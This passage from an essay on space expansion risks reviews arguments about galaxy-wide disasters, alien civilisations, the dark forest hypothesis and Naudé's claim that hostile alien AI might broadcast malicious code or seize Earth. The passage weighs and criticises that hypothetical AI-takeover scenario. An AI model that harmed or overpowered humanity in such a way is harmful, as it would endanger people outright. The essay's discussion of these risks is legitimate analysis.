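Defence would not help against a disaster that spreads from one system to all the others. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (JordanStone, 2026) lists several possibilities, including hostile self-replicating spacecraft and vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If each of 100 billion settled systems had a one in a trillion chance per century of causing such a disaster, the galaxy would face a risk of almost 10 per cent every century. JordanStone's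 probability that such dangers are real varies between 20 and 70 per cent. Ćirković regards the instability of empty space, which vacuum decay requires, as pure speculation.

The possibility of alien life complicates both positions. Ćirković points out that Torres does not consider it. If expanding civilisations always become violent, staying at home would leave humanity defenceless when one arrived. If they can be peaceful, humanity might survive in a kind of nature reserve, but others would shape the rest of the galaxy. JordanStone similarly suggests that aliens might strengthen the case for rapid expansion, because humans could not keep the number of powerful civilisations low by staying at home.

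The argument from defence works only if there are aliens within reach, and even then humanity could protect itself without using every star. Hanson and colleagues estimate that the first meeting is hundreds of millions of years away, which leaves plenty of time for surveys. Ćirković claims that defenders would win, but he allows that their advantage could disappear if one side had far better technology, as might happen when humans met aliens. His reassurance therefore applies to wars among our descendants, and much less to a young civilisation that their machines might find.

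### Is alien AI a reason to hurry?

Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the greatest danger may come from alien AI. He reasons that any advanced civilisation we meet will probably be an AI, because AI on Earth seems likely to overtake its makers and other planets should follow a similar course. Even if people learned to give their own AI good values, they would have no obvious way to do the same for an alien one. An alien AI might do harm without travelling here, by broadcasting a malicious program for a careless civilisation to download and run.

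One of Naudé's two reasons to expect aliens to be hostile is the dark forest hypothesis, named after a novel by Liu Cixin. Civilisations cannot be sure of one another's intentions, and a weak one might suddenly develop better technology, so each has reason to hide and to destroy any other it discovers. Naudé illustrates this with a simple game. Earth chooses whether to broadcast a signal, and an alien civilisation that receives it can reply, stay silent or strike. Both sides score zero unless the aliens strike, in which case Earth loses 1 and the aliens gain a little by removing a possible future threat. The aliens' best response to a signal is to strike, so Earth should stay silent.

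The conclusion depends on leaving out what the aliens might lose by striking or gain by talking. If they would lose k by striking and gain b from peaceful contact, they should strike only if removing the threat is worth more than k + b. Naudé himself mentions one such loss, since a strike could reveal the attacker's position to someone stronger.

Naudé's other reason is that space has limited resources, so civilisations would race to claim them, if only to stop a hostile rival from doing so first. An alien AI might therefore want to take Earth before humans could expand. He acknowledges that both arguments may reflect human habits of thought. AIs that did not evolve through competition might prefer to cooperate or avoid one another.

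He concludes that humanity should speed up its development of AI, maintain economic growth until it can expand into the galaxy, and put more effort into finding out why no aliens are visible. More research into why no aliens are visible would help under almost any view. Speeding up AI is much harder to justify. If the alien AI has a head start of hundreds of millions of years, developing our own a decade sooner would hardly narrow the gap, and it would leave less time to make our AI safe. If no alien AI will arrive for hundreds of millions of years, there is no need to hurry.

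The two arguments also imply opposite behaviour. If space is a dark forest, a civilisation should hide, but one that encloses stars gives off waste heat that others can detect across millions of light years. Naudé repeats a warning from Baum and colleagues that humanity should avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilisation, since others might attack humanity before it became too strong. Someone who took that danger seriously would have a selfish reason to send a few small probes to look around first, and to keep them from multiplying.
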